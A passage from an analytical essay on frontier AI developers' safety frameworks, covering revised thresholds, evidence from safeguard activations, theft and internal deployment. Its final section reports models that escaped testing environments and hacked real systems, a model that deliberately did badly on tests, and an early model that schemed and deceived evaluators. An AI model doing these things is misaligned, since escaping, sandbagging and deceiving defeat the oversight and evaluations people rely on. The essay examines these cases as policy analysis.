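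The complaint that companies changed their rules is harder to answer. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before it had to meet it, and later dropped its commitment to stop if safeguards were late. OpenAI replaced its release rule before it had rated any model High, and Google redefined its biological threshold after a model had set off an alert. Early rules are bound to contain mistakes, and some revisions made the rules stricter, as when Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes in March 2025. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate correction from a weakened promise unless companies log and justify each change.

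Anthropic published reasons for its changes, and several were good. But a company that can rewrite a rule shortly before the rule becomes burdensome has not shown that the rule constrains it. In Lovely's article, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company predicted in early 2024 that voluntary governance would work only until companies got close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure would take over. That prediction has been only partly right. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, yet it held models back later that year.

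### What an activation can show

Imagine two developers. One has accurate tests and adds safeguards when a model is at or near the threshold. The other has tests that reveal little about strong models, and it adds safeguards whenever it is unsure. Faced with a model like Claude Opus 4, the first would probably have activated its safeguards and the second almost certainly would have. Suppose the chances are 80% and 95%, and that an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind of developer. After an activation, the probability that the company has accurate tests is:

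0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46

The observer's estimate has fallen only from 50% to 46%, which counts slightly against the tests. The later laboratory trial with novices adds a little to the evidence against them, because accurate tests would have cleared the models of mid-2025 if those models were in fact well below the threshold.

An activation is much stronger evidence against a third possibility, that the developer keeps a framework for show and never lets it interfere with a product. If such a developer had a 10% chance of activating its safeguards, an activation would be at least eight times as likely from either of the other two kinds. Anyone who expected companies to ignore their frameworks should therefore have changed their mind in 2025. But a developer that takes precautions only when they require little sacrifice would also have activated its safeguards, so the episodes provide little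 evidence about how companies behave when precautions require a lot.

A surprise crossing would be more informative. If a developer had publicly expected a model to stay below a threshold, then changed its plans after testing showed that the model had crossed it, the tests would clearly have caused the response. Neither Anthropic's case nor OpenAI's qualifies, because both companies announced before their activations that they expected to need stricter safeguards. Deep Think comes closer, because Google had been confident that its next models would stay below the biological threshold, then got an alert and added protections. However, Google never found that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview is another partial example, since Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability but had no formal threshold for that ability.

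A withdrawn designation would also be useful evidence. A developer whose decisions follow its tests should sometimes find that a precaution was unnecessary and say so. Anthropic kept the option of returning Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2, but it stopped collecting the evidence that might have justified this. Google decided that Deep Think was below the threshold but did not publish its analysis. I don't hold the lack of withdrawals much against the companies, because existing filters are easy to keep and the next model may need them. But it means outsiders have had no case they can check in which new evidence lowered a designation.

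Claude Sonnet 4 is the best comparison available from 2025. Some of its virology scores fell in the range that called for more evaluation, so a developer that activated safeguards whenever it had doubts would probably have put it under ASL-3 too, but Anthropic did not. The published evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic's tests distinguished the two models or whether it tolerated more doubt about the one it had not already planned to protect.

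In 2026, Anthropic put a hold on releases because its safeguards were not good enough, which is the most useful kind of evidence on whether detecting and then responding works. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the hold delayed some launches. A company that takes precautions only when they require little sacrifice would have been much less likely to do this.

The hold is therefore evidence for the last of the five claims, at least for one company. It is weaker evidence for capability thresholds, because Anthropic did not tie the decision to a threshold.

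It is also hard to tell how much holding back harmed Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the measures, which included a separate delay in training the next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). That might mean investors expected the delays to do the company little harm, or even to help it. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and there were rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the price is a poor measure. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building to safety and security work, which is a more tangible sacrifice.

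### Why expensive responses need better tests

The calculation about precaution also suggests when the 2025 approach stops working. Suppose the response causes a loss of 400 units instead of 1, perhaps because it halts training for a long time, and again prevents half of a harm of 1,000 units. The developer should then act only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 80%. No biological test from 2025 could have supported that much confidence.

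A developer can justify light precautions with poor tests, but it needs good tests to justify burdensome ones. If crossing a threshold would require burdensome safeguards, the company also has a motive to find that its model is below the threshold, or to move the threshold. This is my main reason for doubting that we can learn much from the ASL-3 experience about higher levels, where the required safeguards could be far more burdensome.

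Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince other companies and governments to act, but it wrote that its own uncertainty made for a weak case to outsiders. If a company cannot rule out that its model has reached a threshold, that is a good enough reason for it to switch on filters it has already built, but a much less persuasive reason for a government to slow down an industry.

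Amodei now wants the approach written into law. His proposal, reported by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

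A law would deal with two of the critics' complaints, since companies would no longer be the only judges of their own models and could not rewrite the rules themselves. It would also reduce the fear of losing ground to less careful competitors. But regulators would have the same inconclusive tests. They could put the burden of proof on developers, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did, and block any model not shown to be safe. With current tests, that might block most strong models whose safeguards had fallen behind, including many that are harmless. Some people would welcome that, but blocking them would rest on a judgement about how much risk to accept rather than on a detected danger.

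### Theft, internal use and models that recognise tests

Misuse through a hosted service is somewhat easier to recover from than theft of the model's weights, because the developer can still respond after an attack succeeds, while a thief needs to succeed only once. The weights also exist before launch, so waiting until release to decide on safeguards is too late. Karnofsky therefore wrote that a developer without adequate security should not even store a model that has the dangerous ability.

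In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, the core question for a developer is which capabilities it would be unprepared to handle safely today. It is fairly clear that developers are unprepared for theft by the most capable states. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security strong enough to stop these states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Detecting a dangerous capability in time would not be enough if no company could build the defence it required. The 2025 episodes offer little reassurance even about theft by ordinary criminals, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published results showing how its security held up against simulated theft.

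Rules about releases also do little about what a model does inside the company that built it. In the summer of 2026, according to Johnson, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta found that models had escaped internal testing environments, and some had hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had become the second of the leading developers to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training over such attacks. The companies responded only after models had carried out attacks, which is a bad way to learn of a danger that might be irreversible.

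The problem remained in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Holding back a release might even make matters worse if the company keeps using the model freely in the meantime.

In one encouraging example, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This resembles the 2025 approach, applied earlier in a model's life. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei did not name the model or describe what the tests had found. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to check such decisions in ways outsiders cannot.

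A more basic difficulty is that some models can recognise tests. The biological tests of 2025 assumed that a model would perform as well as it could once developers had removed its refusals and prompted it well. Apollo Research later found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on tests. If a model may do this, a developer that must prove safety would have to treat every capable model as dangerous, regardless of its test results.

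Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards did not address this behavior, because the ASL-3 decision was about what the model could help a person do. A reader of Lovely's article thought it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version, but considered other companies far worse because they neither admitted such risks nor had reasonable mitigations.

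Those safeguards would not have helped much anyway, because a classifier that looks for dangerous biology in a conversation would not stop a model from quietly sabotaging code. Stelling and colleagues found that protections against losing control of a model were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, and that companies typically described open research directions instead of measures they could apply. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had a working filter to switch on when they became unsure about their models' biology capabilities. A developer that was equally unsure whether its model was hiding something would have no comparable safeguard ready, so it would have to rely much more on holding the model back.
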